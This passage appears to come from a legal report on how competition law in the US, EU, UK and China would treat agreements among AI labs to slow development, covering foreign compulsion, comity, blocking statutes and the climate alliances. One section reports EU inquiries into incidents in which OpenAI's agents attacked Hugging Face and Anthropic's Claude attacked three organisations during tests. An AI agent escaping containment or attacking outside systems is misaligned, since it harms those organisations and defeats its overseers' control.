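The territorial condition is easier to meet for the pacing agreement than for the milder common-threshold agreement. A French lab can obey a French cap on training by leaving computers in France idle. But if a model failed a safety test and France ordered the lab to withhold it from customers everywhere, the lab might have to switch it off on servers in Virginia, and the agencies do not recognise the defence for conduct in the United States. If the lab served its American customers from France, it could compare itself to the Venezuelan suppliers, whose refusal to sell oil for a refinery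 in New Jersey took place in Venezuela.

The order must also cover the specific conduct being challenged. During the Second World War, Canada appointed a subsidiary of Union Carbide as its exclusive purchasing agent for vanadium, a metal used in steel. A competitor claimed that the subsidiary had used this position to shut it out of the Canadian market. The Supreme Court held in *Continental Ore v. Union Carbide* (1962) that the appointment was no defence, because nothing suggested that Canadian law or officials had required the exclusion. Similarly, if a government ordered its labs to reduce their combined computing power by a fifth but let them divide the cut among themselves, the labs might still be liable for how they divided it.

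### The vitamin C exporters

A government may later say that it ordered an agreement when other evidence suggests that the companies acted voluntarily. American courts spent more than sixteen years on such a dispute in the vitamin C litigation.

American buyers began suing Chinese exporters of vitamin C in 2005. According to Faegre Baker Daniels' *Supreme Court Decides Animal Science Products v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceuticals* (2018), they accused four companies of fixing the price and quantity of exports to the United States, and the companies replied that Chinese law had required it. China's commerce ministry supported the companies, telling the trial court that it had ordered them to coordinate through a chamber of commerce it supervised.

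The buyers had evidence to the contrary. The chamber had announced in 2001 that the companies had reached their agreement without government intervention. China had also told the World Trade Organization that it had stopped managing vitamin C exports at the end of that year. The trial judge did not accept the ministry's account as conclusive. In 2013 a jury found for the buyers, and the judge awarded them about $147 million. The federal appeals court in New York overturned the award in 2016 because it concluded that it had to accept the ministry's reading of Chinese law if that reading was reasonable.

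The Supreme Court unanimously set that decision aside in *Animal Science Products v. Hebei Welcome* (2018). It held that a court must give a foreign government's statement about its own law "respectful consideration" but need not treat it as conclusive. Conflict of Laws' *Much awaited US Supreme Court decision has been rendered* (2018) quotes the Court's factors for weighing such a statement. They include how clear, thorough and well supported the statement is, who made it, why and with what authority, how transparent the country's legal system is, and whether the government has been consistent. The last factor seemed to favour the buyers, since the ministry's account was hard to reconcile with what China had told the World Trade Organization.

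The exporters still won when the case returned to New York in 2021. Two of the three judges found that Chinese rules had required the companies to coordinate. The chamber stamped a contract only if the price was at or above the agreed minimum, and customs officials released a shipment only if its contract had been stamped. The two judges read the ministry's statement as evidence alongside these rules and concluded that the companies could not have obeyed both countries' laws. They dismissed the case on comity grounds, weighing this conflict with other factors, and did not rely on the compulsion defence.

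This ruling would help a Chinese lab whose government had ordered it to slow down, but a federal court in California, where the Buist case is pending, would not have to follow it. A detailed order that Beijing published before the lab acted would be much better evidence than a brief that a ministry wrote after somebody sued.

### The state action defence in Europe

The EU courts ask how much freedom the companies had. In *BNIC v Clair* (1985), growers and dealers had negotiated minimum prices within the French trade body for cognac, and a ministerial order made their agreement binding on the whole industry. When a dealer, Guy Clair, paid less, the trade body sued him. The European Court of Justice held that the treaty rule against anticompetitive agreements applied because growers and dealers had made the agreement, even though the minister had appointed the negotiators and extended the agreement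 to everyone else.

The Court stated the defence more fully in *Commission and France v Ladbroke Racing* (1997), a dispute over France's monopoly on off-course horse-race betting. Competition rules apply only to what companies do on their own initiative. They do not apply if national law requires the anticompetitive conduct or itself removes any possibility of competing. If the law leaves some room for competition, companies are responsible for any further restriction they impose.

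For the same reason, official approval is usually not a defence. Germany's telecoms regulator had approved Deutsche Telekom's prices, but the Court upheld a €12.6 million fine in 2010 because the company could have changed those prices to avoid squeezing its competitors.

*Consorzio Industrie Fiammiferi* (2003), known as CIF, shows that even a binding law may protect companies only for a time. Italian law had created a consortium of match manufacturers, and a committee made up largely of their representatives divided production among them. The Court held that a national competition authority must disregard a national law that requires companies to break the EU competition rules. The authority cannot punish the companies for what the law forced them to do, but it can punish them if they continue after its decision to disregard the law becomes final.

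A member state that wanted to slow AI development would therefore do better to set the limit itself. If a French law required labs to negotiate a limit with their rivals, the French competition authority might have to disregard that law. If the French parliament instead set the limit after its own assessment of the risks, the labs would be complying with regulation.

### What the airlines said about foreign regulators

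All of these European cases concerned a member state's own laws. In the air cargo litigation, some airlines argued that regulators outside the EU, including in Asia, had required them to coordinate their surcharges. Hong Kong's aviation authority, for example, had to approve surcharges and accepted joint applications from a group of airlines. Many air services treaties also allowed or encouraged airlines to consult one another on prices.

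The Commission concluded that none of these rules had forced the airlines to agree on the surcharges. In 2022 the General Court upheld the Commission's findings on Hong Kong. Still, the Commission had reduced every airline's fine by 15% because regulation of the industry could be seen as encouraging price coordination. A similar reduction would cut the lab's €1.8 billion fine in the earlier worked example by €270 million.

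The Commission looked into what the foreign rules required, which suggests that a genuine order from a non-EU government could count as a defence. The reasoning in Ladbroke supports this, because a company that obeys an order is not acting on its own initiative, whoever gave it. But the Commission has a good reason to resist this defence. If American orders always counted, the US government could legalise a cartel against European customers by making it compulsory, and EU law could not override the American statute in the way CIF shows it overrides a French one. No leading EU judgment has excused a company for obeying a foreign government's order, so labs could not be confident of this defence.

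### Steel, cars and ball bearings

The closest historical parallel to a government-backed pacing agreement is the voluntary export restraint, under which a country's producers limit their sales to another country. Governments often encouraged these restraints to protect jobs in the importing country or to avoid a trade war. Companies held back supply for reasons of public policy, much as labs would under a pacing agreement.

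In 1968, Japanese and European steel producers wrote to the US State Department that they would limit their exports to the United States, and they renewed the promises in 1972. Consumers Union sued the Secretary of State and the producers. In 1973, a district judge declared that the President could not exempt such arrangements from antitrust law. In *Consumers Union v. Kissinger* (1974), the federal appeals court in Washington removed that declaration from the judgment because Consumers Union had dropped its antitrust claim before the judge ruled. The appeals court held only that the President could negotiate the restraints without following the procedure that trade law set for import quotas.

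The steel producers therefore had a president's encouragement but no ruling on whether it protected them. Congress evidently thought they risked liability, because it gave them retroactive immunity in the Trade Act of 1974.

The American and Japanese governments took more care in 1981. Japan had decided to limit car exports to the United States to 1.68 million in the first year. Its trade ministry set a maximum for each manufacturer in a written directive, demanded regular reports and was ready to require export licences if a manufacturer exceeded its share. The US Attorney General, William French Smith, wrote to the Japanese ambassador on 7 May that compliance with the limits would properly be viewed as compelled by the Japanese government, and so should not violate American antitrust law. His letter could not bind a court, but it relied on facts that the steel producers could not cite.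 The ministry had divided the quota itself, so the manufacturers had no need to discuss it with one another.

The European Commission similarly distinguished agreements between companies from restrictions that resulted from a trade agreement between governments or that the Japanese authorities imposed. In October 1972 it published a warning that agreements to restrain Japanese exports to the Community could break the treaty's competition rules. Two years later it found that French and Japanese makers of ball bearings had broken those rules by agreeing to raise the prices of Japanese bearings in France.

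The EU courts have since accepted that informal pressure can sometimes amount to an order. Five importers of Japanese cars had promised the French government to keep their combined share of the French market to about 3%. When rival importers complained, the Commission decided that the government had imposed the limit. The Court of First Instance annulled that decision in *Asia Motor France* (1996). Without a binding law, the Commission needed objective and consistent evidence that the authorities had put irresistible pressure on the companies, such as by threatening measures that would cause them substantial losses. A lab might meet this standard if its government threatened to cancel its contracts or close its data centres unless it joined a pact, but it would not if it joined to stay on good terms with ministers.

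### Seoul and the White House Accord

Government support would not excuse the Seoul commitments of 2024 under competition law. Britain and South Korea convened the summit and endorsed the result, but neither ordered a lab to sign. The commitments also raise little competition concern, because each lab writes its own thresholds. Under the UK government's published text, the labs will take emerging best practice and international standards into account, which would raise more concern if they used this provision to settle on a common threshold.

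The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has a president's signature. On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page document. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026), it commits each company to four measures:

- internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment
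- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it contains no penalties. The companies' wording also makes it hard to argue that they were compelled. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes their statement that they are committed to the measures "regardless of whether this is required of companies". Under Socony-Vacuum, the President's signature does not exempt the Accord from antitrust law, and European authorities would see it only as encouragement from a foreign government.

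Most of the Accord hardly needs an exemption, because a company that hires an auditor is not promising to sell less or develop more slowly. The greater risk is the companies' promise to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the Accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method, so the companies have a lot left to discuss. If they agreed at one of these meetings not to release a model until it had passed a particular test, they would have made the common-threshold agreement, and the Accord would not protect it.

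The government has since become more involved. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December, officials and the companies set dates for carrying out the Accord. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. The White House said the companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet by the same January date. These deadlines make the Accord more specific, but a company that misses one faces no legal sanction. An official who attends competitors' talks can keep them from discussing prices and release plans, which lowers the risk of a violation, but cannot give them immunity if they commit one.

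### Cooperation under the EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act combines orders with encouragement. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and to report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. Under Article 56, the AI Office must also encourage codes of practice that explain how to meet these duties. Developers helped draft the first code, published in July 2025, but no developer has to sign it.

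A post on the European Law Blog argues that the EU increasingly relies on companies to work out compliance together, while Article 101 remains an external limit on that cooperation. The compliance information they discuss may also be commercially sensitive. A risk assessment can show where a company plans to invest, a testing protocol can indicate its costs, and a timetable for safety measures can reveal a release date.

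A group of Portuguese banks exchanged information on their loans, including some that consumer law already required them to disclose. In *Banco BPN* (2024), the EU's highest court said that an exchange required by regulation cannot infringe Article 101 if it has no effect on the market beyond that of complying with the regulation. A Portuguese court then found that the banks had gone further than the law required and upheld the infringement, but an appeal court later held that the case was out of time.

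For the threat-sharing agreement, this protects a lab's incident report to the AI Office, because the Act requires it. The Act does not require the lab to send the same report to its rivals, so if it does, the ordinary rules on exchanging information apply.

The Commission would probably be reluctant to punish cooperation that its own AI Office had encouraged, and it could hardly object to labs following a code it had approved. But the code does not tell labs to agree on a pace of development, so they could not use it to defend an agreement on pace.

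### A treaty carried out by national orders

Some labs now want governments to impose limits. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, quotes Amodei's view that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". It also reports that Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. The labs take little antitrust risk by asking for this, because the Department of Justice and the FTC extend the American protection for lobbying to the lobbying of foreign governments, unless it is only a pretence for interfering with a competitor's business.

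Suppose the United States, the EU, the UK and China sign a treaty limiting the computing power of training runs, and each passes a law requiring its own labs to comply or face heavy fines. A lab that obeys such a law is not making an agreement with a rival, and if somebody alleged that it was, it could cite its own government's order in its defence. British ministers could remove any remaining doubt about the Chapter I prohibition, because the Competition Act lets them exclude agreements to avoid a conflict with the UK's international obligations.

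The protection would depend on how the governments wrote the orders. If the labs negotiated the cap among themselves and governments then made it binding, the Commission could rely on BNIC v Clair to treat the earlier negotiation as an agreement between competitors. The labs should therefore give governments their views and let the governments decide. Japan's car quotas are a good model for dividing a national limit, because the ministry told each company its share.

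The labs would also need to avoid agreeing to more than the law required. If the treaty imposed a 60-day wait before a lab could use a new model to build the next one, and the labs agreed to wait 90 days, their governments' orders would excuse only the first 60. The labs would have restricted competition on their own initiative for the other 30. Each lab could still decide by itself to wait longer.

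Suppose that only the United States imposes the cap, and the EU and China refuse to join. If the American labs had also promised one another to comply, they would have to rely in Europe on the uncertain defence that a foreign government ordered their conduct. But they would gain little from that promise, because the cap would bind each of them anyway.

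## What happens when competition authorities disagree?

When competition authorities disagree, companies can usually still obey all of them. If American law allowed the pacing agreement and EU law prohibited it, the labs could comply with both by not making it. A true conflict arises only when obeying one state's law means breaking another's. In milder disagreements, a court or authority may give weight to the other state's laws and interests before applying its own law, a practice called comity. Comity is largely voluntary, so labs that ask for it may not get it.

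### Permission abroad: Hartford Fire and Gencor

The leading American case on true conflicts concerned insurance. In the 1980s, some American insurers wanted to narrow the standard policies that protect businesses against liability claims, for example by excluding pollution. Nineteen states and many private plaintiffs alleged that London reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had joined a plan to stop reinsuring policies written on the old terms. The reinsurers replied that Parliament regulated their market and that British law allowed what they had done.

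In *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California* (1993), the Supreme Court voted five to four to let the claims proceed. Justice David Souter reasoned that the reinsurers could obey both countries' laws, because British law did not require them to do anything the Sherman Act prohibited. He found no true conflict, so he saw no need to consider other grounds for restraint.

Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the four dissenters, thought the Court should first ask whether Congress had meant the Sherman Act to cover this conduct. In his view, courts should assume that Congress does not regulate foreign conduct when doing so would be unreasonable. The defendants were British companies acting mainly in Britain, under a regulatory system that Parliament had chosen. He called the majority's idea of a conflict "breathtakingly broad" in its consequences, because it would needlessly set American law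 against that of close trading partners.

The dissent has a point about permission, because a government that allows something has made a policy choice, and a foreign prohibition can defeat that choice as thoroughly as it would defeat an order. For example, British ministers might exclude the pacing agreement from the Chapter I prohibition because they think the agreement would make AI safer. If American customers then sued DeepMind, there would be no true conflict under Hartford Fire, since the exclusion would not require DeepMind to join. But if permission were enough to create a true conflict, any government could free its companies to restrict competition in other countries.

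European courts have reached much the same result as the Hartford Fire majority. In Gencor, the mining company argued that the Commission should not have blocked a merger that the South African competition authority had not objected to. In 1999 the Court of First Instance declined to decide whether international law contains a duty of non-interference, but found no conflict because South Africa had not required the companies to merge. It added that neither Gencor nor the South African government had shown how the merger affected the country's vital economic interests. A government that wanted the Commission to tolerate a safety pact would therefore need to explain what it stood to lose, and might still fail.

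### Weighing interests: Timberlane and Empagran

An older American approach gives judges more room to hold back. Timberlane, an Oregon lumber company, wanted to mill wood in Honduras and ship it to the United States. It claimed that Bank of America and others had used the Honduran courts to shut it out and protect rival mills. In *Timberlane Lumber Co. v. Bank of America* (1976), the Ninth Circuit held that an effect on American trade was not enough by itself. Judges also had to weigh American interests against those of other countries, considering among other things:

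- how far American law conflicts with foreign law or policy
- the nationality of the companies and where they mainly do business
- how likely each state is to secure compliance
- how the effects in the United States compare with those elsewhere
- whether the companies meant to harm American trade
- how important the conduct in the United States is compared with the conduct abroad.

Timberlane lost on this test in 1984, because almost everything had happened in Honduras and the effect on American trade was tiny.

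These factors would not help the four American labs much, since they signed their agreement in California and sell to Americans. In the summit variant, the French lab could cite its nationality and its government's support, but its American sales would count against it. A Chinese lab with no American customers would have the best case for restraint by American courts. The New York appeals court weighed similar factors when it dismissed the vitamin C case.

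In *Laker Airways v. Sabena* (1984), the federal appeals court in Washington doubted that judges could do this weighing neutrally. American courts exist to enforce American law, and they have no common standard for comparing interests such as an American one in cheap air fares and a British one in regulating British airlines. The court also noted that judges who used the balancing test had hardly ever declined a case in which the American interest was more than trivial.

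In Empagran (2004), the Supreme Court avoided this problem by building comity into its reading of the 1982 Act. Germany, Canada, Japan and the UK had warned that if foreign buyers could claim treble damages in America, cartel members would be less willing to confess to authorities elsewhere. Justice Stephen Breyer asked why American law should replace another country's judgment about how to protect its own customers. He rejected having judges weigh comity case by case because that would be "too complex to prove workable".

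Hartford Fire and Empagran are more consistent than their tone suggests, because Hartford Fire concerned harm to Americans, while Empagran concerned losses that foreign buyers suffered independently of any harm in the United States.

Comity arguments apply mainly in private lawsuits. The Justice Department considers comity before it brings a case, but its 2017 guidelines state that courts should not second-guess its conclusion.

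### What the authorities have promised one another

The United States and the EU have had a competition agreement since 1991. Each side must notify the other when a case may affect the other's important interests, for example because the conduct took place largely on the other's territory or because the other government had required, encouraged or approved it. Either side can ask for consultations. Each must consider the other's important interests at every stage, using factors much like those in Timberlane.

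A second agreement, from 1998, covers requests for help. If a practice in Europe harms American companies, American officials can ask the Commission to act against it. They would normally suspend their own case if American consumers were not directly affected. Such requests are rare. In 1997 the Justice Department asked the Commission to examine claims that European airlines were favouring Amadeus, a booking system they owned, over its American competitor Sabre. The Commission closed the resulting case against Air France in 2000, after the airline promised Sabre equal treatment.

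If the Commission investigated the pacing agreement, it would have to notify the US government, which could reply that the agreement served American safety policy. The Commission would have to consider this but could still fine the labs. The EU-US cooperation agreements on competition do not give either side a veto or change either side's law. They also do not let the authorities exchange companies' confidential information without consent.

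The 1991 agreement did not prevent a dispute when Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997. The FTC cleared the merger, but the Commission threatened to prohibit it. The American government warned that a prohibition could harm its defence interests, and President Clinton raised the possibility of trade retaliation. The Commission confined its objections to civil aircraft and approved the deal after Boeing agreed not to enforce exclusive contracts with three American airlines. Consultation probably helped to narrow the dispute, but the two authorities still disagreed about the merger.

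The UK lost its place in the EU's cooperation system when it left the EU. The two signed a new agreement on 25 February 2026 (Ribera, *Opening remarks by Executive Vice-President Teresa Ribera at the signing ceremony*, 2026). It covers the Commission, the national authorities of EU members and the CMA, and is the first EU-UK agreement devoted to competition (European Commission, *Newsroom*, 2026). The CMA cooperates with the United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand under a 2020 framework. The UK's 2024 Act also lets the CMA gather evidence for foreign authorities.

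China has looser arrangements with foreign competition authorities. American agencies signed a memorandum of understanding with their Chinese counterparts in 2011. The Commission signed one in 2012 and another, with SAMR, in 2019, and British authorities have signed similar documents. These memoranda provide for discussions and exchanges of views, but they are not treaties, so SAMR could open a case against the labs without breaking a binding promise to consult Washington.

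### The uranium cartel

In the 1970s, governments took opposite sides in a dispute over a uranium cartel. The United States had effectively closed its market to foreign uranium in the 1960s, and prices elsewhere were low. In 1972 producers from Australia, Canada, France and South Africa, together with the British company Rio Tinto-Zinc, agreed on minimum prices and market shares for sales outside the United States. Several governments supported them, and Canada used its export controls to enforce the arrangement.

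The American company Westinghouse had sold nuclear reactors by promising utilities uranium at fixed prices, without securing enough to meet its promises. The price rose from about $6 a pound in 1972 to about $40 in 1976. How much of the rise the cartel caused remained in dispute, since the oil crisis had also increased demand for nuclear power. In 1975, Westinghouse told the utilities that it would not deliver the uranium. After papers from an Australian member of the cartel leaked in 1976, Westinghouse sued 29 producers in a Chicago court for treble damages.

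Other governments then tried to stop the evidence from reaching the United States. Canada made it an offence to disclose documents about the arrangement, and Australia passed a law that let its government prohibit disclosure too. In Britain, the House of Lords refused in 1977 to make Rio Tinto-Zinc's executives testify. Nine foreign producers did not defend themselves in Chicago, so the trial court entered a default judgment against them. The federal appeals court there upheld the judgment in 1980 and complained that the producers' governments had "subserviently" argued their case. The parties settled in 1981.

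That same year, a new Canadian inquiry led to charges against six of the producers under Canada's own competition law. The Supreme Court of Canada held in 1983 that two state-owned companies were immune, and the prosecution of the others collapsed. A government that approved a pact among labs might therefore not always defend it.

The companies faced incompatible demands over evidence, because a Canadian producer could not give the Chicago court its documents without committing an offence in Canada. An AI safety agreement could cause the same problem long before any court decided whether the agreement was lawful.

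### Blocking statutes today

A blocking statute forbids companies to comply with certain foreign laws or orders. The uranium dispute helped persuade Britain to pass one, the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980. If a foreign measure threatens British trading interests, ministers can forbid people doing business in the UK to comply with it or to hand over documents. The Act also bars British courts from enforcing foreign judgments for multiple damages. A British defendant that has already paid such damages can sue in Britain to recover the part that exceeds the claimant's actual loss.

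If DeepMind paid treble damages to American subscribers, it could in principle reclaim two-thirds of the money under the Act, but the subscribers are unlikely to have assets in Britain that it could seize. The Act does not give this right to companies whose main place of business is in the country that awarded the damages, so Google could not use it.

The liquidator of Laker, a low-cost airline, sued British Airways and others in Washington, accusing them of conspiring to destroy Laker. The British government used its powers to forbid the British airlines in the case to comply with American antitrust measures. Courts in London and Washington issued rival injunctions, each to protect its own proceedings. The House of Lords lifted the British injunction in 1984, and the case settled the next year.

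The EU's blocking statute, Regulation 2271/96, forbids European companies from complying with the foreign laws listed in its annex. The EU adopted it to counter American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya, and added newer sanctions on Iran in 2018. The annex does not list the Sherman Act or any other competition law, so the regulation would not help the French lab unless the Commission added such a law.

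A 1968 French law, broadened in 1980, makes it a crime to send commercial documents abroad for use in foreign proceedings, except through official channels. The US Supreme Court held in Aérospatiale (1987) that American judges can demand such documents anyway, after weighing the interests involved. A French lab might therefore have to risk a penalty in one country or the other.

China has several measures of this kind:

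- The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations to give foreign courts or enforcement agencies data stored in China without official approval.
- Commerce ministry rules, also from 2021, let the ministry forbid compliance with foreign measures that unjustifiably restrict Chinese companies' business with third countries.
- The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 lets Chinese companies sue anyone who carries out a foreign state's discriminatory measures against them. Regulations of March 2025 strengthened the law by letting officials restrict the trade, data transfers and government contracts of companies that do not carry out China's countermeasures.

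The rules on third countries could matter if an American court ordered the Chinese lab in the summit variant to end its cooperation with the French lab. The sanctions law is less likely to cover an antitrust ruling that treats all six labs alike. But suppose the American government barred Chinese labs from obtaining a safety certificate, and a multinational bank's Shanghai branch stopped buying their models for that reason. A Chinese lab might then sue the bank in China. If private companies had written the exclusion themselves, the lab would have no such claim and would have to rely on the Anti-Monopoly Law.

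EU judges have considered a claim that Chinese law prevented a company from producing documents. In April 2024 the Commission searched the Dutch and Polish offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, in an inquiry into foreign subsidies, and asked for emails stored in China. Nuctech objected that handing them over would break Chinese law. In August 2024 the president of the General Court refused to suspend the Commission's demand, and an appeal failed in 2025. These were only interim rulings, but they suggest that a Chinese AI lab with a European office could not easily refuse to produce documents about an AI safety agreement.

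### Would the authorities disagree about AI?

European and American authorities have argued openly about how Europe regulates technology companies, but much less about a safety pact. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, spoke at an antitrust conference in New York on 17 September 2026, five days after Amodei's essay. In the excerpt published by the European Commission, she called competition enforcement the "first line of defence" in keeping markets open, but said it can come too late in digital markets, which therefore also need rules set in advance. Her main concern was that large technology companies would use their existing dominance to control AI.

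Her views do not favour an agreement among leading labs, but she did not condemn one in that excerpt. Perlman (2026) reports that a senior American official said on the same day that enforcers needed to hear more about possible AI safety collaborations before deciding whether these were a problem. Labs still had time to explain their plans to enforcers on both sides of the Atlantic.

Ribera has less sympathy for the idea that American companies deserve special treatment. After criticism from the United States and China, she promised that EU rules would apply equally to companies from anywhere (Hirst, 2026, *EU competition chief promises 'sharp' antitrust enforcement with new guidelines*). In December 2025 she had called it her duty to enforce competition law "even in times of weaponisation of trade". But in March 2026 she said that parliaments decide political priorities and trade-offs. If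 she applied that view to AI, she might prefer a law on the pace of development to a private agreement.

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has been much warmer towards the labs. The day before Ribera's speech, she told the European Parliament that she would invite them to discuss how to "support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier", according to Reuters' *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026). Legally, her invitation is only encouragement. The commissioners adopt major competition decisions together, so a pacing agreement could divide the Commission before it caused a dispute with Washington.

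Mark Meador, a commissioner at the FTC, gave the American view in Brussels on 8 October. He warned that growing differences between the US and EU systems could undermine cooperation, and called for proportionate remedies, due process, and respect for sovereignty and comity, according to Crowell & Moring's *7th EU Competition Law Conference* (2026). He complained about the EU's digital regulation, pointing out that six of the seven companies under the Digital Markets Act's strictest rules are American, and that Apple had delayed AI features in Europe because of the Act.

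Meador's principles would let Washington object if the Commission fined four American labs for an agreement they made in California. But he did not say that the United States would defend such an agreement, and FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has been scathing about an exemption. Ferguson has also argued that American businesses should put their own nation's interests first, in a speech in Hungary that MLex said set out a nationalistic vision for enforcement. So he might resent a European fine on the labs even if he disliked their agreement. Washington and the Commission could easily agree that the labs should not limit competition but disagree about who should stop them.

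### Could a safety pact produce a true conflict?

A government order to slow down would not by itself create a true conflict. Suppose Congress capped the computing power each lab could use, and the Commission ordered the labs to end their own pacing agreement. Each lab could comply with both by canceling its promises to the others and staying under the American cap.

| One state's demand | Another state's demand | Can a lab obey both? |
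|---|---|---|
| Permits the pacing agreement | Forbids it | Yes, by not joining |
| Orders each lab to observe a cap | Orders the labs to end their agreement | Yes, by observing the cap separately |
| Orders the labs to set a cap together and honour it | Orders them to stop coordinating | No |
| Forbids a lab to supply a model abroad | Orders it to supply customers there | No, unless it can leave that market |
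| Demands documents about the pact | Forbids sending them abroad | No, unless the second state gives permission |

The third row describes the clearest conflict over a pact. Congress might create a joint body, require the labs to negotiate limits there every quarter, and punish any lab that left. If the Commission ordered the same labs to stop negotiating, they could not obey both. Either side could avoid this fairly easily. Congress could set the limits itself, or the Commission could leave the American scheme alone.

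The situation in the fourth row could arise without any agreement between labs, since the American government has already barred foreigners from using some of Anthropic's models. If the Commission found that a lab had abused a dominant position by refusing to supply a European company, it could order the lab to resume supply. Such orders are rare, and the Commission would have to take responsibility for demanding access to a model that the American government considered too dangerous to export.

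The FTC has also suggested that obeying European rules could sometimes break American law. In August 2025, Ferguson warned technology companies that weakening Americans' privacy or security to satisfy foreign governments might be an unfair or deceptive practice. A company can avoid that problem by following the European rule only in Europe, but a lab cannot confine a training limit to one region.

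A conflict over documents is more likely than any of these, because it doesn't require a government to order cooperation between labs. It could arise as soon as an American court or the Commission asked a French or Chinese lab for its records.

### The AI Act inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission also enforces the EU's AI Act, and may soon open formal cases under it against OpenAI and Anthropic, which would both be natural members of a pact. The cases would concern the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and attacks on three organisations by Anthropic's Claude during tests. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open proceedings that month or in January. Officially, the Commission had only asked for information and was assessing the replies.

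According to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026), the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic two requests each and received the replies on 24 November. It asked how many incidents had occurred, whether they had affected European organisations and how the labs had since changed their risk assessments. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a lab with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion, compared with €5 billion under the competition rules.

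The Act may not cover these incidents, because it contains exemptions for research. Huijts thinks it generally does not cover internal research models or testing before a product reaches the market. But the Article 55 duty to assess and reduce risks includes risks that may come from developing a model, as well as from selling or using it. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. If the Commission succeeds, a lab's safety duties in Europe will begin well before it has a product to release.

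Such duties would not truly conflict with competition law, because the AI Act applies to each developer separately. OpenAI can isolate its test systems better, or delay a release until it has, without asking Anthropic to do the same.

Labs still have a commercial reason to cooperate, since a careful lab may lose customers to faster rivals. A lab also needs to know what regulators will regard as adequate, which depends partly on what other labs do. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reports that in September 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued for industry standards developed alongside government oversight, which they said would help avoid a "race to the bottom". Labs could compare ways of containing an agent without discussing when they will release their next models. Huijts likewise thinks that carefully structured talks on common safety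 standards may be possible if they do not impede new competitors.

The Commission could reduce this commercial pressure by using the AI Act to impose similar requirements on every lab. Article 93 of the Act lets it demand measures to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's sale in the EU, or accept a developer's commitments and make them binding. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic each independently offered to wait 60 days before using a new model to build its successor, and the Commission made both promises binding. Each lab would owe its promise to the Commission and could keep it without coordinating with the other. If they had first agreed between themselves to offer 60 days, the Commission's approval under the AI Act would not necessarily protect that agreement from Article 101. In BNIC v Clair, approval by a public authority did not protect a cognac industry agreement from the same prohibition.

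## What does the collapse of the climate finance alliances show?

Between 2023 and 2025, three international alliances of insurers, asset managers and banks lost many of their members after American officials accused them of breaking antitrust law. Two of the alliances closed, and the third reopened with weaker commitments. European and British authorities published guidance in the same period that favoured cooperation on sustainability, but European companies still left. No court has found that any of the alliances broke competition law. Legal risk, pressure from American politicians and the ease of leaving probably all contributed, so the collapse is an imperfect guide to how an AI safety pact would fare.

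The United Nations backed the alliances. Their members promised to work towards net zero by 2050 across the businesses they insured, invested in or lent to. Net zero means putting no more greenhouse gas into the atmosphere than people take out of it.

### How the insurers left

Eight insurers founded the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance in 2021 and promised to bring the emissions of everything they insured to net zero by 2050. Wilkes's *Breakup of Insurers' Climate Coalition Driven by U.S. Regulation Fears* (2023) reports that in January 2023 the alliance gave members six months to set targets, but let them choose the targets and how to meet them. According to S&P Global, new members also signed a statement that they must not disclose competitively sensitive information. The greater legal danger was that members might together stop insuring oil and gas projects, which could have counted as a group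 boycott, a joint refusal to deal with certain customers.

Departures began before any American official had written to the alliance as a whole.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 March | Munich Re leaves |
| April | Zurich and Hannover Re leave |
| 15 May | 23 Republican state attorneys general write to the remaining members |
| 22 May | Swiss Re leaves |
| 25 May | AXA, which chaired the alliance, Allianz and SCOR leave |
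| By 2 June | Eight more have left, including Mapfre, Tokio Marine and Sompo |

The attorneys general wrote to 30 insurers according to the law firm Debevoise (2023), or 28 according to Wilkes. They demanded documents and threatened legal action. PYMNTS's *Republican AGs pen letter to NZIA members over antitrust concerns* quotes their claim that the push to cut emissions had raised the price of insurance, fuel and other goods. In addition to antitrust law, the Utah Attorney General (2023) cited rules that forbid insurers to change their terms for reasons unrelated to the risk or expense of providing cover.

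Aviva of Britain and Achmea of the Netherlands said they would stay in the alliance. In July 2023 it stopped requiring members to set targets. The UN Environment Programme closed the alliance in April 2024 and set up a discussion forum whose participants make no collective commitments.

### Asset managers and banks

Many of the largest asset managers, which invest other people's money, joined the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative (NZAM), which began in December 2020. Vanguard left two years later, and BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left in January 2025. According to SDG News, BlackRock cited confusion about its practices and legal inquiries from public officials. NZAM suspended its activities within days. According to Ropes & Gray's *NZAM updates signatory requirements*, it stopped tracking what its signatories were doing and removed their names, their targets and its own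 commitment statement from its website.

NZAM relaunched on 25 February 2026. The Net Zero Asset Managers initiative (2026) announced that more than 250 managers had signed its new statement, compared with more than 325 members before the suspension. Signatories set their own targets and strategies. ESG Dive reported that the new statement no longer refers to reaching net zero in 2050, and that fewer of the signatories are headquartered in the United States.

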